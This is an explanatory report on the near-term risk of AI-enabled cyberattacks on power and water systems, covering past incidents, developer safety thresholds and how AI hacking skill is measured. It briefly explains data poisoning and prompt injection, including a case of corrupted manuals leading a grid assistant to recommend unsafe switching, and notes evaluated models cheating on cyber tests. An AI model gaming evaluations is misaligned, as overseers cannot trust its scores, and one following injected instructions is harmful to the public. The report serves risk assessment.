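# AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and attacks on AI systems: judging the near-term risk

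## Background: AI agents, industrial systems and past attacks

A cyberattack on critical infrastructure is an attempt to use computers to disrupt a system whose failure harms the public, such as power, water, health care, finance or communications. States and criminals attempted such attacks well before AI was of much use to them. AI companies now offer models that can run commands on a computer and search software for flaws, and some attackers used them in 2025 and 2026. So it is now a practical question whether AI could carry out a damaging attack, or help someone carry out one they otherwise could not.

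AI systems are also targets. A utility that lets an AI assistant read its manuals and recommend repairs gives intruders something new to tamper with. In *SoK*, a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe the traditional division of threats into attacks using AI and attacks on AI. They find it too coarse. In one of their examples, an intruder corrupts the engineering manuals or incident tickets that a grid operator's AI assistant draws on. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and an operator under time pressure accepts it, so an attack on an AI system harms the grid. The division is still worth keeping because the two kinds of attack differ in the evidence available and in who can act on it. Researchers can measure a model's hacking ability in a laboratory, and defending against it falls largely to utilities and software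 makers. The security of an AI system depends mostly on whoever builds it and whoever connects it to other systems.

Judging the risk from attackers who use AI as a tool means estimating uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. An AI-written program may give a lone amateur a great deal of uplift, but it gives little to a team of experts who could have written it themselves in a day. AI companies try to limit uplift with safeguards: refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring and limits on access. These safeguards depend on the company keeping control of the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who has the weights can run the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on machines that its developer cannot monitor.

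Attacks on AI systems include theft of a model's weights, data poisoning and prompt injection. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

### How a language model comes to operate a computer

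An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, read the result and act again. The model by itself only takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot act on another machine. Engineers therefore wrap it in an ordinary program, often called a scaffold, which gives it a goal, a list of tools and a fixed format for requesting one. The tools might let it run a command, open a web page or read a file. When the model writes a request in the right format, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request.

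An agent asked to repair a broken website might list the files, open the one with the settings, correct a wrong value, restart the site and check that the page loads. An agent can use the same loop for hacking, for example by trying a login, reading the error message and trying something else. The hard part is keeping track of the goal over hundreds of such steps and noticing when an earlier assumption was wrong. Each step also costs money, so testers set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write during one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). A larger budget allows more tries, so a difference in budget alone may give the same model two different scores.

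Testers measure an agent's skill in several ways. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking exercise that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network where the agent can attempt a full multi-step attack. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

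### How a utility's systems fit together

Engineers call the computers that monitor or control physical equipment operational technology (OT), as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards agency, describes how the parts of an OT system connect.

The office network carries email, billing and staff records. It is in constant contact with the outside world, and people open attachments on it. NIST recommends separating it from the plant network with a buffer network and firewalls, so that no traffic passes directly between the two, and using separate logins for each. Some plants also install a gateway that passes data in one direction only. Operational technology (OT) was once isolated, with specialised hardware and its own protocols. Companies have since connected it to their business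 systems and opened it to remote access, and NIST warns that it is now far less isolated.

Supervisory screens, or human-machine interfaces, sit behind the boundary. Operators use them to watch the process and change its set points, the values it is supposed to hold. The level below the screens consists of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that open valves, run pumps or switch equipment. For example, a sensor reports the level in a tank, and the PLC compares it with the set point and starts or stops a pump. The loop runs without human attention and repeats every few milliseconds or every few minutes, depending on the process.

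The physical process is a further obstacle. An intruder who controls every computer in the plant still has to find a command that does harm, and physical effects can take time, as when a tank overflows. Some critical processes also have safety systems that detect unsafe conditions and return the equipment to a safe state. People can often run the plant without the computers. NIST advises designing systems to step down gradually from full automation to emergency operation, with operators more involved, and then to manual operation with no automation.

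*CrashOverride Malware* (2017), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), points out that common industrial protocols lack authentication, so a field device may carry out a valid command without checking who sent it. Some older hardware cannot support a fix. An intruder who reaches the control network may therefore not need another flaw to send commands, which makes the boundary more important.

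### The stages of an intrusion

According to Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Case Study*, a fictional exercise from a US Department of Energy laboratory, the attackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 entered the companies' office networks, moved from there to the control networks, and then caused the outages. The laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) gives more detail on the 2016 attack. The attackers probably got into the transmission company's office network early that year by phishing, or sending deceptive emails. In December they began capturing logins, which they used to reach a substation outside Kyiv through a device connected to both the office and control networks. They mapped the equipment there, and just before midnight on 17 December they launched software that took the substation out of service. The company restored power by hand.

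Attackers can gain first access to a system with a guessed or stolen password, or by using an exploit. An exploit is code or input that uses a technical flaw to make a system do something its owner does not allow. The most prized exploits use a zero-day, a flaw the maker has no fix for yet, usually because it does not know about it. A hardened target is patched, well configured and built to resist attack, so exploits for older flaws fail on it. A defended target has people or software that watch for intruders and respond. Many systems have only one of these protections.

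Separate logins for a plant's control systems can stop an intruder who has already compromised its office network. An intruder who gets past them has to work out which controller runs which machine, and the plant may not be fully documented. Issuing a harmful command takes engineering knowledge more than computer skill, and sustaining the harm means outlasting the operators' efforts to recover.

The 2015 attack gives direct evidence that these stages fail separately. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* draws on a US team's interviews with staff at Ukrainian organisations. The team learned of intrusions at three electricity distributors, which lost power, and at three other organisations, which suffered no operational effect. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on the same attack identifies 21 techniques. The attackers used ten of them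 before the outage, over a period that may have lasted 575 days. Stopping the initial phishing would have stopped what followed. The 2016 attack fell short at a late stage. The attackers tried to disable four protective relays, devices that disconnect equipment when a fault threatens it. The laboratory infers that they wanted the grid to be in an unsafe state when engineers restarted it by hand. The outage lasted little more than an hour.

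An attacker with an even chance of passing each of an attack's five stages gets through all of them about 3% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because real attackers retry, and one who is good at an early stage is probably good at others. If the same attacker tries 50 similar plants, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one complete success is about 80%. Attempts that take little effort can therefore matter in large numbers, even when any single one would probably fail.

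### The record before AI

Six incidents between 2010 and 2024 show what human attackers achieved, though the evidence for them is uneven. Stuxnet, malicious software that came to light in 2010, spread by thumb drive to computers with no internet connection, according to a report to the US Congress, *The Stuxnet Computer Worm* (Kerr, Rollins and Theohary, 2010), which described its target as unknown at the time. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, linked Stuxnet to Iran's removal of about 1,000 uranium centrifuges because the timing fit an Iranian official's account of when a virus reached the country's nuclear sites. The institute noted that Iran's president admitted to trouble in a limited number of centrifuges, while another official said that vigilance had prevented any harm.

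The US account of the 2015 attack in Ukraine rests mainly on interviews, because the team could not examine the technical evidence independently. In a conference talk on the 2016 attack, Slowik (2018) said it was still an open question how the attackers penetrated the control network. The facts below about Colonial Pipeline and Muleshoe, Texas, are second-hand. They come from Hammer, a newsletter writer, who cites testimony to the US Senate for Colonial Pipeline and the US Treasury for Muleshoe. WaterISAC (2023), the water sector's information-sharing body, told its members that the Aliquippa case was part of a wider campaign.

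| Target | Entry | Effect | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran (Stuxnet, public in 2010) | Probably a removable drive | Loss of about 1,000 centrifuges, by inference | Disputed; Iran credited its own vigilance |
| Three electricity distributors, Ukraine, 2015 | Probably phishing, then staff logins | About 225,000 customers without power, for up to six hours | Engineers went out and worked the substations by hand |
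| Transmission substation near Kyiv, 2016 | Probably phishing, then staff logins | Power cut in Kyiv and its region for just over an hour | The company went over to manual control and began restoring power within 30 minutes |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | Old remote-access account with no second login check | Disruption of business systems; the company shut the pipeline as a precaution | The attack hit business systems, and the shutdown was the company's own decision |
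| Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, 2023 | Controller on the open internet with its factory password | Defaced screen at a pumping station that serves two townships | Staff took the controller offline and ran the station by hand |
| Muleshoe, Texas, 2024 | Guessed password on a vendor-run control screen | Overflow of a water tank for about 30 to 45 minutes | The known damage was one overflowing tank |

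Most of these break-ins were simple. The attackers used a factory-set password at Aliquippa and a guessed one at Muleshoe, and those in Ukraine logged in with real staff accounts. Many other controllers were as exposed as Aliquippa's. The December 2024 update of CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) attributes the campaign that hit Aliquippa to a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and counts at least 75 compromised devices in the United States, at least 34 of them in water and wastewater. The devices were connected to the internet with a default password or none. Hammer, citing the US Environmental Protection Agency, reports that over 70% of the water systems the agency had inspected since September 2023 violated basic security requirements.

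The attacks with large physical effects required knowledge of the target as well as access to it. In the Iranian campaign, the attackers erased the controllers' programs and loaded replacements with no inputs or outputs, which stops a device from doing its job but takes no understanding of the water system it controls. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 knew how an electricity company would respond to a blackout and prepared for it. They overwrote the software on the converters that let the control room reach its breakers, scheduled the backup power for phone systems and data centres to switch off, and flooded one company's call centre with calls. The companies were still running their substations by hand two months later. The 2016 software used the specific protocols of electrical equipment, and CISA judged that attackers would have to modify it before it could work against American systems.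 Stuxnet, if it did wreck the centrifuges, must have required detailed knowledge of how they ran.

Attackers' ignorance of the process may not be the only thing that protects a small water plant. A group that wants publicity may deface a screen and stop there even if it could do more, and CISA's original advisory, *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors*, left open whether the attackers had intended or achieved anything deeper. Attackers can also cause serious disruption without understanding the process. Colonial, for example, shut down its pipeline itself. In February 2020, according to Hammer's summary of a CISA report, ransomware encrypted the operators' screens at an American gas company but never touched the controllers. The company kept control of its pipeline but could no longer see properly what the line was doing, so it closed the line for about two days.

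"Near-term" here means the next one to two years from December 2026. Industrial equipment lasts a long time, so most controllers in service at the end of 2028 will be ones that utilities are running now. AI models change within months, so attackers' tools can improve much faster than the plants in that time. Utilities can still make some fixes quickly, such as changing a factory-set password in an afternoon.

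## Stating the danger as a claim that can be tested

No test can count against the claim that "AI can attack critical infrastructure" until someone specifies who attacks, with what help, against which system, to what effect and at what cost. Suppose a chatbot helped a criminal write a convincing email to a utility's staff, but the email didn't cause a power outage. One person could cite the email as evidence for the claim and another could point to the lack of an outage as a reason to doubt it, without contradicting each other.

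A testable claim has to name the attacker, who might be a novice, a criminal group, a state or an AI agent that nobody is directing. The same help is worth more to a novice than to the team that cut power near Kyiv in 2016. The claim also has to describe the help: which model, which tools, how large a token budget, and whether the safeguards are on. A test with the model's refusals switched off indicates how much help someone who holds the weights could get, which is more than an ordinary customer gets.

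A testable claim needs to specify the target, since an exposed controller like the one at Aliquippa is easier to attack than a plant with separate logins and no direct route in from the office network. It should describe hardening and defence separately, because a fully patched plant may have nobody watching it at night. It also needs to name an effect that an observer could confirm, such as a defaced screen, an overflowing tank or a six-hour blackout.

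*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) argues that the main danger of advanced AI is that it could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. On that view, asking whether AI makes an attack possible is not enough, because experts can already carry out many attacks and are limited by time and money. A success rate means little without the cost of each attempt, since an attack that works once in a thousand tries costs $5,000 per success if each try costs $5, and $50 million if each try costs $50,000.

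### Uplift and autonomy

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory distinguish two ways in which AI could add to the danger. With uplift, the AI collaborates with a human attacker and lowers the skill the attacker needs. With autonomy, the AI is the main operator and carries the attack from reconnaissance to the final objective. The researchers assess uplift with capture-the-flag tasks, because each task tests a separate skill that an attacker might borrow. To assess autonomy, they want whole attacks in realistic settings, with defences that the agent has to adapt to.

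Capture-the-flag tasks are a debatable test of uplift because the agent usually works alone. Its score shows which skills it could offer a person, but not how much the person would gain. Measuring the gain requires comparing two groups of people who attempt the same task, one with the AI and one without.

A model can provide a lot of uplift with little autonomy, or the reverse. Suppose 50 novices try to stop the pumps on a simulated water network with only a search engine, and two succeed. Another 50 can also consult an AI model, and 20 succeed, so the model has raised the success rate from 4% to 40%. The same model might fail in all 50 attempts when it runs as an agent, because it loses track of the plant's layout and nobody is there to correct it. Now suppose a stronger model succeeds in 40 of 50 attempts alone, while a team of experts succeeds in 45 of 50 with or without its advice. This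 model is highly autonomous but does not raise the experts' success rate. It might still let them attack many more plants at once, and it would greatly improve the chances of a novice, who would only have to start it. A figure for uplift therefore can't be interpreted without knowing who receives the help.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's open-weight model Beam as a "capable assistant" for routine exploitation, not an "autonomous operator" that could carry out a difficult intrusion from start to finish. The evidence was a set of 50 capture-the-flag tasks that Beam attempted with no human involved. Reflection therefore observed the limits of Beam's autonomy directly, but had to infer how well Beam would assist a person.

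### Where developers draw the line

Several AI companies publish thresholds, which describe capabilities dangerous enough that the company promises extra safeguards once a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for cybersecurity, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at larger scale, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and requires them during development as well if the model is Critical.

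A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With tools but no human help, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits, whatever their severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

Because one condition is enough, a model can be Critical for its exploits alone, without ever having completed an intrusion.

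In the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems", "many" rules out a single lucky find but gives no number. "Hardened" excludes easy targets such as the Aliquippa controller, and "real-world" excludes practice software. "Critical" could mean systems that run essential services, or software that a great many people depend on. OpenAI's description of the associated risk mentions attacks on military and industrial systems, which favours the first, narrower reading. But *Path to Astra* (2026), the post in which OpenAI first gave this rating to a model, GPT-6 Astra, includes a plain-language version that refers only to "many well-protected systems". The expert-led tests described in the post used a browser and an operating system, not industrial equipment. Utilities use browsers and operating systems too, so the finding matters to them, but it does not establish that Astra could operate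 a substation.

OpenAI has also described High in two ways. A separate post about cyber resilience describes it as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The framework's wording is about automation, but the post's wording also includes uplift, because it counts assistance. A model that could coach a human intruder through an industrial network but automate nothing would be High under the post's description and possibly not under the framework's.

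Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework bases its threshold on harm. A model crosses the threshold if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). In the paper's own formula, expected harm is the number of attempts in a year, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, multiplied by the damage from each success. A model that doubled only the number of attempts would therefore double the expected harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out that a model could be High by OpenAI's definition and still fall below Google DeepMind's threshold. That could happen if the model were very skilled but few attackers could get access to it.

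Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments. Version 2.2 described attacks that might pose serious risks and left the exact threshold for later. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category, according to Anterola and colleagues, although Anthropic still tests for cyberattack skills. The company sorts cyber risks into tiers in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that these tiers have no explicit link to thresholds. The same paper quotes the thresholds used by Amazon and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

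Reflection's definition for Beam covers two outcomes. One is a major attack on critical infrastructure that kills or injures people, does catastrophic economic damage or badly disrupts essential services. The other is a broader shift in the balance between attackers and defenders that favours attackers. A model is "Critical" if it contributes decisively to either outcome and no released open model, and no frontier model without robust safeguards, could have done the same. Reflection rated Beam "Limited".

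| Developer and level | Who acts | Target | What crosses the line | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Mostly the model | "Reasonably hardened" targets, or none specified | Removing bottlenecks to attacks at scale | Bottlenecks that exist now |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model | Hardened targets; for exploits, "many" critical systems | Working zero-day exploits, or novel attacks from start to finish | Not stated |
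| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Not stated | Extra expected harm at "severe scale" | Attacks without generative AI |
| Amazon | A person with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Not stated | Finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | Other public research and tools |
| G42 | Mostly the model | "Unsecured or secured" targets | Automated operations that could cause "critical damage" | Not stated |
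| Reflection AI, Critical | Not stated | Critical infrastructure, or the overall balance | A decisive contribution to either harm | Open models, and frontier models without robust safeguards |

None of these thresholds specifies every part of the claim, and none gives the cost of an attack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve companies' safety documents, recommends that companies tie the risk they will accept to measurable indicators. To take an invented example, a model might cross the threshold if it cut the cost of a given attack tenfold for someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, three months and $1 million of computing. A tester could design an experiment to check that.

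The choice of comparison can change a rating even when the model stays the same. Under Reflection's definition, a dangerous model might count as Critical if its developer released it first, but as Limited if a rival had released an equally dangerous one the month before. Each release raises the baseline for the next. Measuring risk this way has some justification, because withholding a model achieves little if attackers already have an equivalent one. But many small increases could add up to a large increase in danger without any company exceeding its own threshold. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar concern about companies that measure their risk relative to competitors.

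### Which words a tester can measure

Some of OpenAI's terms have clear tests. Testers can check whether an exploit works, a software maker can confirm whether it already knew about a flaw, and an observer can count how often a person stepped in. But the wording about human involvement changed from "without human intervention" in the framework to "without a person guiding each step" in the announcement about Astra. The later wording would allow some human help.

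"Many", "hardened", "novel" and "severe" depend on judgement. A company could make most of them measurable by committing to details in advance, such as working exploits in at least seven of ten named products, each fully updated and on its recommended settings. OpenAI does set scores beforehand that indicate when a model may have crossed a threshold, but an outside critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document gives no details of the tests. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness across the industry when they scored companies' documents against 65 criteria. Every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, often because words such as "severe" were not tied to a measurable condition. The scores apply to what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

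Companies have good reason to update their numerical thresholds often, because nobody knows exactly what the next dangerous capability will look like and a fixed score on a fixed test can become obsolete within months. They can reasonably cite these problems in defence of vague wording, but the problems are a weak reason to have no numbers at all.

Numbers for harm do not resolve this either, because OpenAI attaches very different ones to nearly the same description of a model's skills. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Yet its top cyber tier repeats the wording of the *Preparedness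 Framework*'s Critical level almost exactly. The dollar thresholds differ more than a hundredfold, so readers cannot judge from the description alone how much damage to expect.

### When a developer judges its own model

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which senior management can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process. The framework allows for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It also provides for independent testing when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible".

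On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold and that OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for release. Between those dates OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The 2025 version called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether that satisfied the rule, because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged the result.

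The rating delayed a major product, which is some evidence that OpenAI did not understate what Astra could do. But a high rating can also advertise a product. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and released it to vetted customers as a tool for finding and exploiting flaws. The more dangerous error is a low rating that nobody outside the company can check. Independent tests reduce that risk but don't remove it. Reflection used automatically scored tasks from an outside firm, Irregular, but decided for itself what the scores meant. It also counted in Beam's favour that an open release would help defenders, which is a judgement about society and not something a hacking test can measure.

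### A warning about water utilities, rewritten

Consider the warning "AI will soon let hackers shut off a town's water." Nothing could refute it, since "soon" never expires and "hackers" could be anyone. A version that a test could refute might read:

> In December 2027, at least 30% of people with a computing degree but no industrial experience will be able to interrupt the supply from a replica of a small water utility for eight hours, using the strongest open-weight model then available. No more than 10% will manage it with only a search engine and public tools. Each person has 40 hours, and those with the model may spend up to $1,000 on running it. The replica has current patches, no factory passwords and a plant network separate from its office network. One operator is on duty and is allowed to run the pumps by hand.

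The claim includes the eight hours because stored water can cover a short stoppage, and the operator because staff at Aliquippa kept their station going by hand. The percentages are a choice. Someone who would worry about a 5% success rate can use 5% instead, but the test would then need more people.

A tester could recruit 80 people and randomly assign 40 of them to use the model. If the true success rate with the model were 30%, six or fewer of those 40 people would succeed only about 2% of the time. The tester can therefore announce beforehand that six or fewer successes will refute the first half of the claim. Nine or more successes in the group without the model would refute the second half, because that would happen less than 2% of the time if the true rate were 10%.

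If both groups did well, the utility would be in danger, but AI would not be the main reason. This would probably happen if the replica had Aliquippa's factory password. If both groups did badly, the claim would fail for novices but remain untested for criminal groups and states. To test autonomy, the tester would run the model as an agent against the same replica and count how often it succeeded without human help. Either result would apply only to the models available that month, and a stronger model could overturn it.

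## Measuring single hacking skills

Most measurements of AI hacking ability come from capture-the-flag tasks, which test one skill at a time and need no human participants. They are easier to set up than an experiment with 80 recruits and a replica water utility, which would take months to arrange.

### How testers build and score a task

In a capture-the-flag task, an agent has to find a piece of hidden text, the flag, in a small isolated system. The task's builder gives the system a weakness and puts the flag where only someone who has exploited that weakness should be able to read it. The agent might face a website that handles unusual input badly, or a finished program that it has to figure out without the source code (reverse engineering). It works until it submits the flag or uses up its token budget. A program then checks the submitted text, and the agent gets no credit for partial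 progress.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a suite of 96 such tasks and grades them by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the make-up of a 70-task subset the institute uses for comparisons over time.

| Level | Who could typically solve the tasks | Number of tasks |
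|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

The same model can get quite different scores with different tools. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how testers spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold by refining its instructions and giving it better tools. The model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. A low score may therefore mean only that the tester put little effort into the scaffold.

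Scores also depend on how testers count repeated attempts. Some, such as AISI, report the average over all attempts. Others count a task as solved if any attempt works, as OpenAI did with 12 attempts on its own capture-the-flag set. An agent with a 10% chance on each of 12 independent attempts has a 72% chance of at least one success, so it could score 10% or 72% depending on the rule.

Retries don't always help that much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had had a 55.9% chance on every attempt at every task, it would have solved about 96% within four. Sol must have been reliable on some tasks and almost never able to solve others, and an attacker who needed one of the latter would gain little from more attempts.

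AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its two easier levels and has allowed up to 50 million on the two harder ones. Its study of these limits found that raising them changes how difficult a task agents can solve and how fast the best models appear to improve. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so a low limit understates the latest progress. The cost is small by an attacker's standards. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $15 per task on tasks that it solved every time.

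Capturing a flag proves only that the agent obtained the flag's text. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers need to read the record of the agent's actions as well as its score.

### From apprentice tasks to expert tasks

According to the AISI trends report, the best models solved fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. Progress on the expert tasks came later but was faster. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of each task with up to 50 million tokens per run.

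Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises a further comparison that AISI published soon afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. Mythos Preview's score was more than four points lower than in the first announcement, perhaps because the tasks or the runs had changed. Since its score moved that much under the same model name, a gap of under three points is weak grounds for ranking GPT-5.5 above it. The expert level also has few tasks, and in the 70-task subset each one is worth 12.5 points.

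The second comparison still shows that the ability did not depend on something only Anthropic knew how to do, because two companies reached about the same level within weeks of each other. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind when AISI compared them in mid-2026.

Many of these tests have since become too easy for the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company has retired its capture-the-flag set because it is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate one model from the next. Irregular, the outside testing firm, still gave Astra 22 single-skill challenges, and Astra solved 20 of them at least once. Its average success rate was 100% both in finding and exploiting flaws and in simulated network attacks, but 52% in evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, which an attacker needs most against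 a defended target.

### How a time horizon works

A success rate depends on the mix of tasks, so a tester can lower it by adding hard ones. A time horizon avoids some of this problem by relating success to how long each task takes a person. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, developed the method for software tasks.

1. Testers find out how long each task takes a human expert, by timing experts or asking them for an estimate.
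2. They run the model on every task, usually several times, and record how often it succeeds.
3. They fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. Success normally falls as tasks get longer.
4. They read off the length at which the curve passes through a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%.

METR uses a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

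Here t is the time the task takes an expert, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and the slope β sets how sharply the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is one half.

Suppose a hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1. A two-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so the formula gives a 27% chance of success. For a 30-minute task, the chance is 73%. For an 80% chance, β × (log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. The task must then be 1.39 doublings shorter than an hour, which makes it about 23 minutes long.

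The slope strongly affects the 80% horizon. A model with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of only about 9 minutes. The two models would look equal on a chart of 50% horizons, though the second is much less dependable on short tasks. An attacker who can retry freely may care more about the 50% figure, while one who gets a single chance would want the 80% figure or a stricter one.

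AISI credits METR's method for the 50% horizons in its trends report. Its later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, concentrates on 80% horizons. The post describes the same procedure but gives no equation, so AISI probably fits the same kind of curve, though its exact formula could differ. AISI's inputs do differ from METR's. It uses hacking tasks and limits every attempt to 2.5 million tokens. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the others. With this setup, AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at 16 minutes.

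### How fast the horizon has grown

AISI measures the pace by fitting an exponential curve to the horizon of the best model at each date. It estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. At the first rate, the horizon would become about 2.8 times as long in one year and 8 times as long in two. At the second, it would become about 5.9 times as long in one year and about 34 times as long in two.

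Part of the change comes from the starting date. The 8-month doubling time in the AISI report is based on data going back to early 2023, when the best models managed tasks of less than ten minutes, while the 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. When AISI left out each model in turn, the faster doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it does not depend on any single model.

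Others have found a similar pace. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method to hacking tasks with help from ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, or growth of about 4.3 times a year. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Together, the three studies are weaker evidence than independent ones would be, because they share a method and test many of the same models. If self-contained tasks suit AI better than real work does, all three will overstate what the models can do in practice.

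Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend, but AISI could not say by how much. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Fitting a logistic curve requires some failures to show where success begins to fall. There were almost no failures, so a horizon of 15 hours fits the results about as well as one of 100 hours.

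Six tasks are also too few to establish a model's reliability. If AISI had picked the six at random from all hacking tasks that take an expert about ten hours, a model able to solve 80% of such tasks would have had a 26% chance of solving all six. AISI also has few human timings for the six, which adds uncertainty about how long they take people.

If AISI raised the token limit, success rates would become too high for it to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable by restricting the newest ones, so the horizons understate what someone with a larger token budget could achieve. AISI has been building harder tests instead. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, used a cyber range. The 5.9-fold yearly growth is best read as describing the period up to February 2026. It gives no reason to expect a slowdown since then, but it does not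 give a figure for the models that attackers will have in 2028.

### When the model may have seen the answers

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the answers to a test. Hacking tests are prone to it because security researchers publish flaws after software makers fix them, often with an explanation of how an exploit works. A later model's training data will include more of this material, so its score can rise without any gain in skill.

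ExploitBench, for example, contains 41 published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the agent receives the faulty version, the fix and a short description, and has to write a working exploit. Graders check 16 stages of progress, the last of which is running code of the attacker's choice. An agent that reaches the last stage in any of five attempts gets full marks for that flaw. Government testers in Britain and the United States also use the benchmark, for instance in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

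GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI warns in the system card that contamination may have inflated this result. For example, Astra failed to exploit the flaw in one task but got full marks by recalling a different published flaw and using that to take control. Recalling published flaws is a real ability that an attacker could use against outdated software, but it would be useless against a fully patched system.

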